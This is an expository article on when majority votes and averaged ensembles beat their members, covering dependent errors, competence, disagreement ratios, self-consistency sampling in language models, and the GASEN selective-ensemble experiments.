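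Part of the derivation holds without independence. For two categories, a vote of three beats its strongest member if the other two overrule it correctly more often than wrongly. In the invented example of the five classifiers, B and C correctly overrule A on five inputs and never overrule it wrongly, so the vote of the three beats A. But without independence, the individual accuracies no longer determine how often the other two overrule the strongest member correctly or wrongly.

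### What dependent errors can do

If errors are dependent, a majority vote can be much more or less accurate than Condorcet's formula predicts. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, listed every way three classifiers can each get exactly six out of ten items right. There are 28 such arrangements if the classifiers are treated as interchangeable. The majority vote gets from four to nine of the ten items right, depending on the arrangement.

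Counting correct votes shows why. Three classifiers that are each right six times cast 18 correct votes, and the majority needs two of these to get an item right. A third correct vote on the same item is wasted, as is a lone correct vote on an item the majority gets wrong. In *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp (2003) call the case with the fewest wasted votes the pattern of success and the case with the most the pattern of failure.

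| Arrangement | All three right | Exactly two right | Exactly one right | None right | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of success | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| An arrangement in between | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Another in between | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Pattern of failure | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.4 |

In the pattern of success, the 18 correct votes are spread over nine items, each getting exactly the two it needs for a majority. In the pattern of failure, every item gets either one more correct vote than it needs or one fewer. Independent classifiers would fall between these extremes, with an average majority-vote accuracy of 0.648.

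The counting argument extends to any odd number M of members voting on two categories, with average accuracy p. The vote's accuracy can't be higher than

2pM/(M + 1), or 1 if that is smaller,

and it can't be lower than

[(2p − 1)M + 1]/(M + 1), or 0 if that is larger.

For three members with accuracy 0.6, these formulas put the accuracy of the vote between 0.4 and 0.9. For three at 0.9, the range is 0.85 to 1, so even very accurate members can produce a vote that is worse than any one of them. As M grows, the lower limit for members at 0.6 falls towards 0.2 and the upper limit reaches 1. A vote of three members at 0.4 can reach 0.6. When errors are dependent, then, member accuracy above 1/2 is neither sufficient nor necessary for a vote to improve on its members.

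Of the 28 arrangements, 12 beat the independent vote, 11 have a vote accuracy of exactly 0.6 and five are below it. With 100 items, Kuncheva and colleagues found 36,151 arrangements, of which 41% beat the independent vote and 31% fell below 0.6. These shares count each arrangement once, so they are not probabilities. Kuncheva and colleagues say that nobody knows which arrangements are most likely in real experiments.

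In the pattern of success, every pair of classifiers has the same negative dependence, so when one is wrong, the other is more likely than usual to be right. This supports the common advice to look for members that fail on different inputs. But the dependence between pairs doesn't determine how accurate the vote is. In the arrangements with vote accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, every pair of classifiers disagrees on four items and is jointly wrong on two. These ensembles differ in how the errors of all three classifiers coincide.

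### Why a vote can have twice the average error

The lower limit on accuracy is also an upper limit on error, and the reasoning behind it covers any number of categories. If the members' average error is e, then M members cast eM wrong votes per input on average. The vote can fail only on inputs where at least half the members are wrong, since a category with more than half the votes always wins. For odd M, each failure therefore uses up at least (M + 1)/2 wrong votes, so the share of inputs on which the vote fails is at most

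2eM/(M + 1).

With three members, this is 1.5 times the average error, and it approaches twice the average error as the number of members grows. Kim and colleagues trace the factor of two to work published in 1998.

Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, describe an ensemble that comes arbitrarily close to this limit. In a version with round numbers, 50 of 101 binary classifiers are perfect, and the other 51 are all wrong on the same 10% of inputs and right on the rest. The 51 outvote the 50 on those inputs, so the ensemble's error is 10%, while the average error of its members is about 5%.

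The mean of the members' predictions never has a larger squared error than the members have on average, but a majority vote can be less accurate than its average member unless we add a condition on how the errors are distributed.

### Competent ensembles

Theisen and colleagues propose a condition called competence. Let W be the share of members that are wrong on a given input. An ensemble is competent if, for every t between 0 and 1/2, the inputs with W from t up to but not including 1/2 are at least as common as those with W from 1/2 to 1 − t. In other words, among the inputs decided by a given margin or less, the majority vote is right at least as often as it is wrong, whatever the margin.

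They prove that a competent ensemble is never worse than its average member. If 40% of the members are wrong on an input, the vote is right and a randomly chosen member has an expected error of 0.4, so the vote gains 0.4 over that member. If 60% are wrong in a two-category problem, the vote is wrong and the random member has an expected error of 0.6, so the vote loses 0.4. More lopsided votes gain or lose less, because nearly all the members agree with the result. Competence ensures that each loss can be matched with a gain at least as large, so the total can't be negative.

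The ensemble of 101 classifiers is not competent, because its majority vote is wrong by 51 votes to 50 on 10% of the inputs and is never right by a similarly narrow margin.

The Stanford encyclopedia gives a closely related condition for juries, called "tendency to competence". It requires circumstances in which a voter has a 55% chance of being right to be at least as common as those in which the chance is 45%, and likewise for every other pair of chances equally far above and below 50%. This condition must hold at each margin separately, whereas Theisen and colleagues add up the inputs over a range of margins. Both conditions allow some inputs on which most members are wrong, as long as there are enough favourable ones to balance them.

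Competence seems to be common in practice. Theisen and colleagues checked it on test data for random forests, bagged classifiers and several kinds of neural network, including networks tested on deliberately corrupted images. Competence held in every case except two of the seven language tasks on which they tested BERT, a language model from 2018. The violations there were small and may have been noise from small samples.

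But the theorem does not compare the vote with the best member. The five classifiers in the invented example form a competent ensemble, because they lose ten inputs by three votes to two and win at least 13 by the same margin. The only other inputs they lose are the five hard ones. Their vote is still less accurate than A. The independent voters at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 are also competent, and their vote is almost 11 points less accurate than the strongest of them. Theisen and colleagues' statement that competent ensembles "never hurt performance" refers to performance relative to the average member.

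### Disagreement compared with error

Competence guarantees that the vote doesn't lose to the average member, but not that it gains anything. To predict the gain, Theisen and colleagues define an ensemble improvement rate, which is the share of the average member's error that voting removes. If the average error is 10% and the vote's is 7%, the improvement rate is 0.3. They compare it with the disagreement-error ratio,

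disagreement-error ratio = average disagreement rate / average member error.

The average disagreement rate is the probability that two members drawn at random give different answers. The draws are independent, so the same member can come up twice. For a competent ensemble and K categories, Theisen and colleagues prove that

ratio ≥ improvement rate ≥ [2(K − 1)/K] × ratio − (3K − 4)/K.

The upper limit holds for any ensemble, whether or not it is competent. A vote can be more accurate than a member only on inputs where their answers differ, and a random member differs from the vote no more often than from another random member. If members rarely disagree, voting can therefore improve only slightly on their average accuracy.

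With two categories, the lower limit is the ratio minus 1. If the members' average error is 10% and two random members disagree on 15% of inputs, the ratio is 1.5, so voting removes at least half of the error and leaves at most 5%. If they disagree on only 4%, the ratio is 0.4, and the vote's error is between 6% and 10%. With ten categories, the lower limit is 1.8 times the ratio minus 2.6, which guarantees an improvement only if the ratio is above about 1.44. These limits explain why the amount of disagreement means little by itself. A disagreement rate of 4% would be high if the members' error were 3%, but low if it were 20%.

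The upper limit also has a consequence for the best member. In the example with 4% disagreement, the vote's error is at least 6%, so it is certain to lose to a member with an error of 5%. More generally, a vote can beat its best member only if

average disagreement rate > average member error − best member's error.

This looks like the condition for the mean under squared error, with the disagreement rate in place of the ambiguity. That condition was necessary and sufficient for the mean, but it is only necessary for a vote. The five invented classifiers meet it, with a disagreement rate of about 17% and a gap of 10 points between the average and best errors, yet their vote is less accurate than A.

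### Trees and networks that fit their training data

When Theisen and colleagues varied the size of the individual models, the improvement rate followed the ratio closely. The correlation was at least 0.96 in six of the eight combinations of data set and model type, and about 0.8 in the other two, both on thyroid data. The slope differed between random forests and another kind of bagged classifier on the same data, so the same ratio can correspond to different improvement rates. The ratio can't be calculated before training, because it requires at least two trained members and labelled data to measure their errors.

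The clearest pattern involved interpolating models, which make no errors on their own training data. Many modern neural networks are large enough to do this. For bagged classifiers built on random features of the data, the ratio and the improvement rate both peaked at the size where the models first fitted their training data perfectly. Both fell beyond that size, and the ratio dropped below 1 for large enough models.

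Image-recognition networks behaved similarly. Theisen and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks, varying the networks' width and the number of images used in each training step. Every ensemble with a ratio below 1 consisted of interpolating networks, although some ensembles close to the boundary had a high ratio. BERT also fitted the pattern. The experiment used 25 versions of the model, trained from different random starts and then adapted to each task with a relatively small data set. On all seven tasks, the ratio was below 1 and voting helped little.

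Random forests were the exception. As the trees were allowed more leaves (end points at which a tree assigns a category), the ratio and the improvement rate rose until the trees fitted their training samples perfectly, and then stayed level. They levelled off because a tree that makes no training errors has nothing left to split and stops growing, whereas a network can keep getting larger. Theisen and colleagues conclude that trees are particularly well suited to ensembles at every setting they tried.

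However, a high improvement rate doesn't mean a low error, since it can also result from members that are individually poor. An ensemble of dissimilar models can have a high improvement rate and still do much worse than its best member.

Kim and colleagues later tightened the limits on the vote's error with a quantity they call polarization. For two categories and no ties, polarization is the vote's error divided by the probability that two randomly drawn members are both wrong. They proved that it is at most 2 for competent ensembles and conjectured that it is below 4/3 for independently trained interpolating networks. In their tests on images, all but one of the interpolating models were below 4/3.

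A polarization of 4/3 gives a noticeably more useful limit than a polarization of 2. With an average error of 10% and a disagreement rate of 8%, two random members are both wrong on 10% − 8%/2 = 6% of inputs. A polarization of 2 would limit the vote's error to 12%, which is weaker than the competence guarantee of 10%. A polarization of 4/3 would limit it to 8%, so the vote would beat the average member by at least two points, but a best member with an error of 5% could still beat the vote.

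## What happens as more members are added

Suppose the same procedure produces every member of an ensemble, so that none is expected to be better than another. Mattei and Garreau show that whether adding members then helps, on average, depends on the loss function. Under squared error or cross-entropy, the expected loss never rises as the ensemble grows. Under classification error, it can fall, rise, or do one and then the other.

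### Squared error and cross-entropy

A loss is convex if averaging two predictions never gives a higher loss than the average of their losses. Squared error and cross-entropy are both convex, and the proof assumes little beyond convexity.

The three temperature forecasts are 19, 22 and 25 degrees, and the actual temperature is 20. The three pairs of forecasts have means of 20.5, 22 and 23.5, which average 22, the same as the mean of all three forecasts. The squared errors of the pairs are 0.25, 4 and 12.25, or 5.5 on average, while the squared error of the full mean is 4. For an ensemble of any size K, the mean of the K predictions is the average of the K means that result from leaving out each prediction in turn. If the loss is convex, the full mean therefore can't have a higher loss than those smaller ensembles have on average.

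The argument so far holds for any members. To extend it to growing ensembles, Mattei and Garreau assume that the members are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information about how they will perform. Every group of K − 1 members then has the same expected loss, and the expected loss of all K members can't exceed it. Mattei and Garreau credit the inequality to Marshall and Proschan, who proved it in 1965 for a purpose unrelated to ensembles.

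The result is an average over the members one might have drawn, so adding a particular member can still increase the error. For example, adding the forecast of 25 to those of 19 and 22 raises the squared error from 0.25 to 4.

For squared error, the bias-variance-covariance formula implies that adding the K-th member lowers the expected loss by (variance − covariance)/(K(K − 1)).

Adding a member can make an ensemble worse even when all the members are equally good on their own. Mattei and Garreau give the example of two independent members and a third that copies the first. If all three are unbiased with a variance of 1, the mean of the first two has an expected squared error of 0.5. Adding the copy raises it to about 0.56, because the first member now counts twice.

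### Classification error

Classification error is not convex, because it stays at 0 while the correct category has the highest score and jumps to 1 when another category overtakes it. Mattei and Garreau therefore consider the prediction that the ensemble's mean would approach on each item with unlimited members. The expected error on an item eventually falls with each added member if this limiting prediction is right, and eventually rises if it is wrong.

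"Eventually" means from some size onward, but the theorem doesn't specify that size. With more than two categories, the rising half of the theorem also requires the correct category to have the lowest average score, so it doesn't cover items where the correct category comes a close second. The theorem also sets technical conditions on the members' scores.

Mattei and Garreau illustrate both results with photographs of skin lesions. They trained a small network on 1,548 images to distinguish melanomas from a benign condition, using dropout, a technique that switches off a random half of the units in some layers. They left dropout on during testing, so that each run of the network gave a different prediction, and averaged the predictions. On 443 test images, over 500 repetitions, cross-entropy fell steadily as the ensemble grew, but accuracy showed no steady trend. Accuracy rose on the images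 where the limiting prediction was right and fell on those where it was wrong, while cross-entropy fell on both groups.

Numerical predictions can show the same split if the loss isn't convex. In another experiment, Mattei and Garreau averaged people's guesses of the ratings that upcoming films would receive. The squared error fell with the size of the crowd for all three films they plotted. They also tried two losses that level off for large errors, so that they penalize a 40-point error little more than a 30-point one. With these losses, larger crowds did better on one film and worse on the other two, where the average guess was more than ten points out.

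Adding a member to a plain vote can also lower its accuracy if it makes the number of voters even, because only even-sized votes can tie. Condorcet already noticed this. Suppose each voter is right with probability 0.7, independently, and a tie counts as an error. The accuracy with one, two, three and four voters is 0.7, 0.49, 0.784 and 0.652. If a coin toss settles ties, the sequence becomes 0.7, 0.7, 0.784 and 0.784.

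Liu (2026) proves in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* that, with fair tie-breaking, an even number of voters is exactly as accurate as the odd number just below it. If one vote is deleted at random from an even-sized group, a majority survives because it leads by at least two votes, and a tie becomes a one-vote win for either side with equal probability, just as a coin toss would decide it. The rest of this section therefore compares odd numbers of voters.

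### Easy and hard items together

Suppose voters choose between two options and err independently on any given item. Each voter is right with probability 0.7 on an easy item and 0.4 on a hard one. The table shows the accuracy of a majority vote for different mixtures of easy and hard items.

| Share of easy items | 1 voter | 3 | 5 | 11 | 21 | 101 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.922 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 1 |
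| 80% | 0.640 | 0.698 | 0.733 | 0.787 | 0.814 | 0.804 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.550 | 0.568 | 0.577 | 0.584 | 0.574 | 0.510 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 0.490 | 0.482 | 0.473 | 0.449 | 0.414 | 0.315 | 0.3 |
| 0% | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.247 | 0.174 | 0.021 | 0 |

With equal numbers of easy and hard items, accuracy peaks at 11 voters and ends below that of a single voter. With 80% easy items, it peaks at about 0.818 with 31 voters, then falls only slightly. With 30% easy items, accuracy falls with every added pair of voters.

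To find which mixtures do what, consider adding two voters to a group of 2n + 1. They can change the outcome only if the vote was decided by a single vote. If the correct side was one short, both newcomers must be right to rescue it; if it was one ahead, both must be wrong to overturn it. The difference between these two probabilities is the change in accuracy on an item that each voter gets right with probability q:

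(2n + 1 choose n + 1) × [q(1 − q)]ⁿ⁺¹ × (2q − 1).

The last factor is positive for easy items and negative for hard ones. The middle factor governs how quickly the changes die away. It is 0.21ⁿ⁺¹ for the easy items here and 0.24ⁿ⁺¹ for the hard ones, so the losses last longer than the gains. If a is the share of easy items, overall accuracy rises at this step only if

a/(1 − a) > ½ × (8/7)ⁿ⁺¹.

For the step from one voter to three, this requires an easy share above 4/11, or about 36%. The right-hand side grows without limit, so accuracy eventually falls for any mixture that includes hard items. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls if the easy share is above 4/11, and falls from the start if it is below. In the limit, the vote gets all the easy items right and all the hard ones wrong, which is better than a single voter only if the easy share exceeds 4/7, or about 57%.

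Accuracy falls late because items near 0.5 take the most votes to settle. The hard items, at 0.4, are closer to 0.5 than the easy ones, at 0.7. By 21 voters, accuracy on the easy items can barely rise further, but accuracy on the hard ones can still fall by 17 points. If the easy items were closer to 0.5 than the hard ones, say at 0.6 and 0.1 respectively, overall accuracy could dip first and recover later.

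A single voter's accuracy is a poor predictor of what happens as more voters are added. Liu constructs several sets of items on which one voter is right 75% of the time. If voters are always right on three-quarters of the items and always wrong on the rest, accuracy stays at 75%. If they are always right on two-thirds of the items and right a quarter of the time on the rest, accuracy falls towards 67%. If they are right with probability 0.9 on 70% of the items and 0.4 on the rest, accuracy rises up to five voters and then falls towards 70%.

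### Asking one language model many times

A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question on different attempts. Self-consistency, a popular technique, samples several worked solutions from a model and returns the most common final answer. These samples fit the assumption of equal members better than almost any other ensemble because, given the question, they are independent draws from one distribution, and none is better in advance. But they all answer the same question, which may be one that the model tends to get wrong.

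Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, that more samples can hurt. They asked GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions and averaged their results over 1,000 runs. On 500 factual claims, each with four possible verdicts, the accuracy of the vote first rose and then fell as the number of samples grew from 2 to 1,000. The same happened on high-school physics questions. When they separated the claims by difficulty, accuracy rose steadily on the easy ones and fell steadily on the hard ones. On one hard claim, the model chose the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so a vote over many samples would almost always be wrong.

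Chen and colleagues also analysed mixtures of two difficulties. Their theorem gives the right threshold, 4/11 in the example above, but the wrong curve shape on each side of it. It predicts steady improvement for the half-and-half mixture, where performance actually peaks and then declines. Their formula for the best number of samples is sound, and gives 10.4 for this mixture against a true optimum of 11.

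As more samples are added, the vote settles on the model's most common answer to each question, so its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which that answer is right. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls this share the modal ceiling and measures it using 256 solutions to each of 500 competition mathematics problems from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. A single solution was right about 27% of the time. The vote reached 45% by about 64 samples and barely changed after that. At least one of the 256 solutions was right on 88% of the problems, so a method that always picked a correct solution when there was one would have scored almost twice as high as the vote. The correct answer had an outright majority on only 20% of the problems, but it often won with less than half the votes because the wrong answers were scattered over many alternatives.

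Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, collected at least 80 answers per question from 11 open-weight reasoning models on up to four mathematics and science benchmarks. They estimated that an unlimited vote would be more accurate than one sample in all 35 combinations of model and benchmark they report, by between 0.3 and 23 percentage points. The comparison covers only the two ends of the curve, so some models may have done slightly better with a moderate number of samples than with an unlimited vote, as in the 80% row of the table. They also discarded answers that their software couldn't read, which they say helps some of the weaker models.

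*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) reports that, on 198 graduate-level science questions, a vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for Llama-3-8B, both small models. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. A question that the model gets right 5% of the time can lose only five points, but it counts as harmed just as much as one that loses forty. A question that the model gets right 40% of the time can gain sixty points if the correct answer is the most common one. The share of questions harmed is therefore a poor measure of whether to vote, although it does show that the modest average gain combines large gains and losses on individual questions.

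The other recent measurements also show that harm is concentrated on hard questions. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) sorts questions into five levels of difficulty and finds that voting over 50 samples helps on easy ones and is neutral or harmful on hard ones. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) finds that in 80–90% of the cases where voting over five samples from small models did harm, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes.

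The level of agreement among samples does not reliably indicate on which questions voting will help. Bahuguna tried accepting the leading answer when at least three-quarters of the first eight samples agreed, and voting over 64 samples otherwise. This used about a third fewer samples than always voting over 64, but was no more accurate. On the questions with the most agreement, Llama-3-8B's most common answer was right only 29% of the time.

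Agreement is more useful for saving computation. Komiyama and colleagues stop sampling once they are confident which answer the model gives most often. On one mathematics benchmark, averaging about three samples per question matched a fixed vote of ten, and averaging about ten matched a fixed vote of 100. The method finds the same answer as a large vote with fewer samples, but that answer can still be wrong.

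### Predicting a larger ensemble from a smaller one

Training another large network takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know beforehand how much adding it would improve the ensemble. Kim and colleagues estimate the error of a majority vote among many classifiers from only three trained ones.

The predicted vote error depends partly on how disagreement grows with the ensemble. The average disagreement rate includes pairs in which the same member is drawn twice, which happens with probability 1/N for N members. If two different members disagree on 12% of inputs, the average rate is therefore 8% for three members and 10.8% for ten, and it approaches 12% as more are added. The prediction also depends on polarization, which Kim and colleagues found to be nearly constant on a given data set, whatever the design of the networks. In the earlier example with two categories, an average error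 of 10% and a disagreement rate of 8%, a polarization of 4/3 corresponds to a vote error of 8%. If disagreement rises to 12% and polarization stays the same, the vote error falls to about 5.3%. Kim and colleagues report that their predictions were quite accurate for several types of network and several sets of images.

Predicting the accuracy of larger votes requires some assumption like constant polarization. Liu proves that for two-option questions, J labelled answers per item determine the accuracy of votes up to size J, but don't in general determine the accuracy of any larger vote. Testing more items doesn't help, because two sets of items can give the same results with J answers per item but different accuracies in larger votes. In *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026), Liu shows that two labelled answers per item still give upper and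 lower limits on the accuracy of a vote of three and of an unlimited vote. A specific forecast between those limits requires a further assumption about how difficulty varies.

### Adding a member known to be weaker

None of these results justifies adding a member already known to be worse. Such a member isn't exchangeable with the others, and Mattei and Garreau say a weighted average is then more advisable than a plain mean. They also exclude boosting, because each of its members depends on the ones before it.

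One part of their proof does apply to a fixed set of unequal members: leaving one out at random never lowers a convex loss on average. But someone who knows which member is weak would leave out that one. Suppose three models have uncorrelated errors and mean squared errors of 1, 1 and 10. The mean of all three has an error of 12/9, or about 1.33. The three pairs have errors of 0.5, 2.75 and 2.75, which average 2, so the full ensemble beats a random pair on average, as the proof implies. However, it is worse than either good model alone, and its error is more than twice the good pair's.

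## The "many could be better than all" result

Removing a member can improve an ensemble even when the ensemble is already more accurate than each of its members. Zhou, Wu and Tang (2002), in *Ensembling Neural Networks*, worked out exactly when this happens, both for plain averages and for majority votes. They also built GASEN, a method that chooses which networks to keep. The paper's subtitle, "Many Could Be Better Than All", gave the result its name. At the time, most people who trained several networks combined all of them, and Zhou and colleagues pointed out that nobody had proved this was a good policy.

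The "could" in the subtitle is easy to overlook. An earlier conference paper by Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2001), *Genetic Algorithm Based Selective Neural Network Ensemble*, claimed that a chosen subset is superior "in some cases". The download page for LAMDA's *GASEN* software describes the method as "better than directly ensembling all the neural networks available", without that qualification. In 2010 the journal that published the 2002 paper ran a one-page correction, Zhou, Wu and Tang's *Corrigendum to Ensembling neural networks*.

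### When to drop a member from an average

The two-member formula for the error of a mean extends to any number of members. For a plain mean of N members, the mean squared error, E, is the average of all the error moments:

E = (sum of C_ij over all i and j)/N².

The moments form a square table with one row and one column per member. The diagonal holds each member's mean squared error, because C_ii = E_i. Every other moment appears twice, because C_ij = C_ji.

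Dropping member k deletes its row and its column. Together they contain 2N − 1 entries, which add up to twice the sum of C_ik over the other members, plus E_k. The smaller ensemble's error is the average of the (N − 1)² entries that remain:

error without k = [N²E − 2 × (sum of C_ik over the other members) − E_k]/(N − 1)².

This is no greater than E if the expression in square brackets is at most (N − 1)²E. Since N² − (N − 1)² = 2N − 1, rearranging gives Zhou and colleagues' condition for dropping member k:

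(2N − 1)E ≤ 2 × (sum of C_ik over the other members) + E_k.

Dividing both sides by 2N − 1 turns the left side into the average entry in the whole table and the right side into the average entry in member k's row and column. A member should be removed if its own entries are, on average, at least as large as the table's. In a pool of 20 networks, E_k is only one of member k's 39 entries. The other 38 depend on how its errors correlate with the other networks' errors, so they can easily outweigh its individual accuracy.

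Perrone and Cooper had published an equivalent test ten years earlier, in their inequality for adding a network to an average. They compared the new network's entries with the error of the ensemble without it, whereas Zhou and colleagues used the error of the ensemble with it. The two tests always agree, because the average of the full table lies between the average of member k's entries and the average of the rest. The 2002 mathematics for averages was therefore not new, but Zhou and colleagues added a version for votes, a practical method and a large set of experiments.

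### Losing to a subset and losing to the best member

Three models with uncorrelated errors show how far apart the thresholds for these two kinds of loss can be. The first two models each have a mean squared error of 1, and the third has an error of E₃. Averaging all three gives an error of (2 + E₃)/9, while averaging only the first two gives 0.5. The condition for dropping the third model is 5 × (2 + E₃)/9 ≤ E₃, which simplifies to E₃ ≥ 2.5. The full average is worse than one good model alone only if (2 + E₃)/9 exceeds 1, which means E₃ > 7.

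| Error of the third model, E₃ | Error of the mean of all three | Against the good pair (0.5) | Against one good model (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | better | better |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | equal | better |
| 4 | 0.67 | worse | better |
| 7 | 1.00 | worse | equal |
| 10 | 1.33 | worse | worse |

For any E₃ between 2.5 and 7, the full ensemble beats its best member, but a subset beats the full ensemble. Someone who compared the ensemble only with its best member might never discover that dropping a model would improve it.

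The range widens quickly with the size of the pool. If the models' errors are uncorrelated and N − 1 models have an error of 1, dropping the remaining model helps once its error exceeds (2N − 1)/(N − 1), but the full average is worse than a single good model only when that error exceeds N² − N + 1. With 20 models, these thresholds are about 2.05 and 381. If the bad model's error falls between them, the ensemble still beats its best member but would do better without the bad model.

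Correlated errors lower the first threshold much further. Suppose every pair of models has an error correlation of 0.6, and 19 of the 20 models have an error of 1. Removing the twentieth then improves the ensemble if that model's error is above about 1.03. But the improvement may be too small to matter, even when the condition for removal is met. If the twentieth model's error is 1.2, removing it lowers the ensemble's error from about 0.626 to 0.621, an improvement of less than 1%.

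Zhou and colleagues illustrate their condition with an ensemble made of copies of a single network, which they call an extreme example. Every entry in the table is then the same, so the two sides of the condition are equal and dropping a copy doesn't change the ensemble's error. Showing that a smaller ensemble can be *more* accurate takes a case like the third model with an error of 4.

### When to drop a member from a vote

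For majority votes, Zhou and colleagues assume two categories and count a tie as half an error. Removing one voter can change the result only on items where the ensemble tied or decided by one vote.

In an ensemble with an even number of members, removing member k changes the result only on ties. Each tied item goes to the side that k voted against, so the ensemble gains half a point if k was wrong and loses half a point if k was right. In an ensemble with an odd number of members, removing k changes the result only on items decided by one vote in which k voted with the majority. These items become ties, so the ensemble again gains half a point if k was wrong and loses half a point if k was right. In both cases, the condition for dropping k is that it is wrong at least as often as it is right on the items where its vote matters.

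The five invented classifiers from the first section show how this works. Their vote is wrong by three to two on ten inputs, with D and E in the majority each time. Suppose that A, B and C are all right on the four inputs where only one of D and E fails. The vote is then right by three to two on 13 inputs, where A, B and C outvote D and E. D's vote affects the result only on the ten inputs that the vote gets wrong, so dropping D turns those inputs into ties and raises the expected score from 85 to 90. E is wrong on all ten ties, and dropping it as well raises the score to 95.

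A should stay, because its vote matters on all 13 of the narrow wins and on no more than five of the narrow losses. Its successes and failures on other inputs don't affect whether the ensemble needs it. A member's overall accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to its value in a vote, because most of its correct answers may be on inputs that the others would have got right anyway.

### Why one cannot simply drop every member that fails

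Both conditions test the removal of one member from a particular ensemble. Removing a member changes the table of moments or the set of close votes, so it may also change which of the remaining members meet the condition. Mattei and Garreau give an example with two independent models and a copy of the first. Dropping either the original or its copy lowers the error of the mean, so both meet the condition for removal. But dropping both leaves a single model, whose error is higher than that of all three together.

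The same problem affects methods that rank members once and keep the top few. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (2026) ranks classifiers by their contribution to the full ensemble's vote, with ties broken at random. Keeping the top-ranked classifiers consistently gave some of the most accurate smaller ensembles, but other rankings sometimes did better on two combinations of data and classifiers. The paper explains that the classifiers there had similar accuracy, so the rankings depended on how each method treated tied items. It adds that a member's contribution to the full ensemble may differ from its contribution to a smaller one. One remedy is to recalculate the contributions after each choice.

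A complete search would have to compare every non-empty subset of the networks. Perrone and Cooper noted that N networks have 2^N − 1 of these, which is 1,048,575 for 20 networks and about a thousand times as many for 30. Zhou and colleagues say that even checking their conditions takes too much computation in real applications. This seems overstated for averages. Twenty networks have only 210 distinct error moments, and once these are known, testing a member takes a single sum. The harder problems are searching through the combinations and estimating the moments accurately from limited data.

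### How GASEN chooses

GASEN (Genetic Algorithm based Selective Ensemble) searches over weights instead of subsets. In the 2002 experiments, it worked as follows.

GASEN first trained 20 networks, each on its own bagged sample of the training data. It then used a genetic algorithm to search for a set of weights, one per network, that minimised the weighted ensemble's error on validation data. The algorithm starts from many random sets of weights, scores each one, and repeatedly creates new sets by mixing the better ones and making random changes. GASEN then kept the networks with a weight above 0.05 and discarded the weights. It combined the remaining networks using a plain average for numerical predictions and an unweighted vote for categories.

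Zhou and colleagues considered calculating the best weights directly from the error moments, but this often fails when some networks are nearly identical. They dropped the weights at the final step because they believed that using weights both to select and to combine networks would fit the validation data too closely.

Two details of this design affect how to read the results. The first is the threshold of 0.05. GASEN scales its 20 weights to add up to 1, so they average exactly 0.05 and can't all exceed it. Zhou and colleagues write that all the networks join the ensemble if every weight exceeds the threshold, but that could never happen with these settings. GASEN had to discard at least one network on every data set, even if the full ensemble was best. If the initial weights were spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about ten networks would have passed the threshold before the search began.

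GASEN drew its validation data at random from the same examples it used for training. With bagged samples of the usual size, each network would already have trained on about 63% of the validation examples, so a network that had memorised its training examples would score too well in validation. This could have led GASEN to choose networks badly, but it didn't inflate the published scores, because Zhou and colleagues measured those on separate test examples.

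### The experiments

Zhou and colleagues tested GASEN on 20 data sets with between 1,000 and 5,000 examples each. The ten regression tasks used artificial data generated from known formulas with added noise. The ten classification tasks came from a public collection and included credit records and thyroid diagnoses. The networks were very small, with a single hidden layer of five units. Each result is an average over ten-fold cross-validation, with ten ensembles trained per fold.

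The paper reports errors relative to a single network trained the same way, so a value of 0.337 means the ensemble had about a third of that network's error. Zhou and colleagues also tested two variants of GASEN. GASEN-w kept the evolved weights when combining the selected networks, and GASEN-wa used the evolved weights to combine all 20 networks.

| Version | Relative error, regression | Relative error, classification | Networks kept, regression | Networks kept, classification |
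|---|---|---|---|---|
| GASEN: select, then combine equally | 0.337 | 0.706 | 3.71 | 7.10 |
| GASEN-w: select, then use the weights | 0.337 | 0.806 | 3.71 | 7.10 |
| GASEN-wa: keep all 20 and use the weights | 0.336 | 0.707 | 20 | 20 |

GASEN kept about 19% of the networks in regression and 36% in classification, according to the paper's tables, but the text swaps the two percentages. The text also defines classification error as the share of test examples predicted *correctly*, which must be another slip, since lower values are better in the tables.

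The comparison with bagging is the most direct test of "many" against "all", because bagging combined 20 networks of the same kind with equal weights. In regression, GASEN was better than bagging on eight of the ten tasks and about equal on the other two. In classification, it was better on five, comparable on four and slightly worse on one, LED-24. GASEN also kept the most networks on LED-24, an average of 10.66, which is roughly the number that random weights would have produced.

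The results against AdaBoost and a regression variant of it were more mixed. GASEN was better on seven regression tasks and eight classification tasks, about equal on three, and worse on two. Boosting was also the least stable method. It did worse than a single network on three classification tasks, which bagging and GASEN never did. The paper shows the errors of bagging and boosting only as bar charts, so it is easier to tell how often GASEN did better than by how much.

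### Where the gains came from

GASEN-wa kept every network, and statistical tests found no significant difference between its results and GASEN's. The experiments therefore don't show that discarding members is necessary for the higher accuracy, since giving the better networks more influence worked just as well. GASEN's advantage over GASEN-wa was a smaller ensemble, which needs less storage and less computation per prediction. Training didn't take less computation, because both versions train all 20 networks and run the same search.

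GASEN-w's poor result in classification is harder to explain. On Allbp, one of the thyroid data sets, its relative error was 0.418, against 0.186 for GASEN and 0.210 for GASEN-wa. Zhou and colleagues blame overfitting from using the weights twice, and suggest that the regression tasks were unaffected because their artificial data had less noise. That may be right, but they didn't test it separately.

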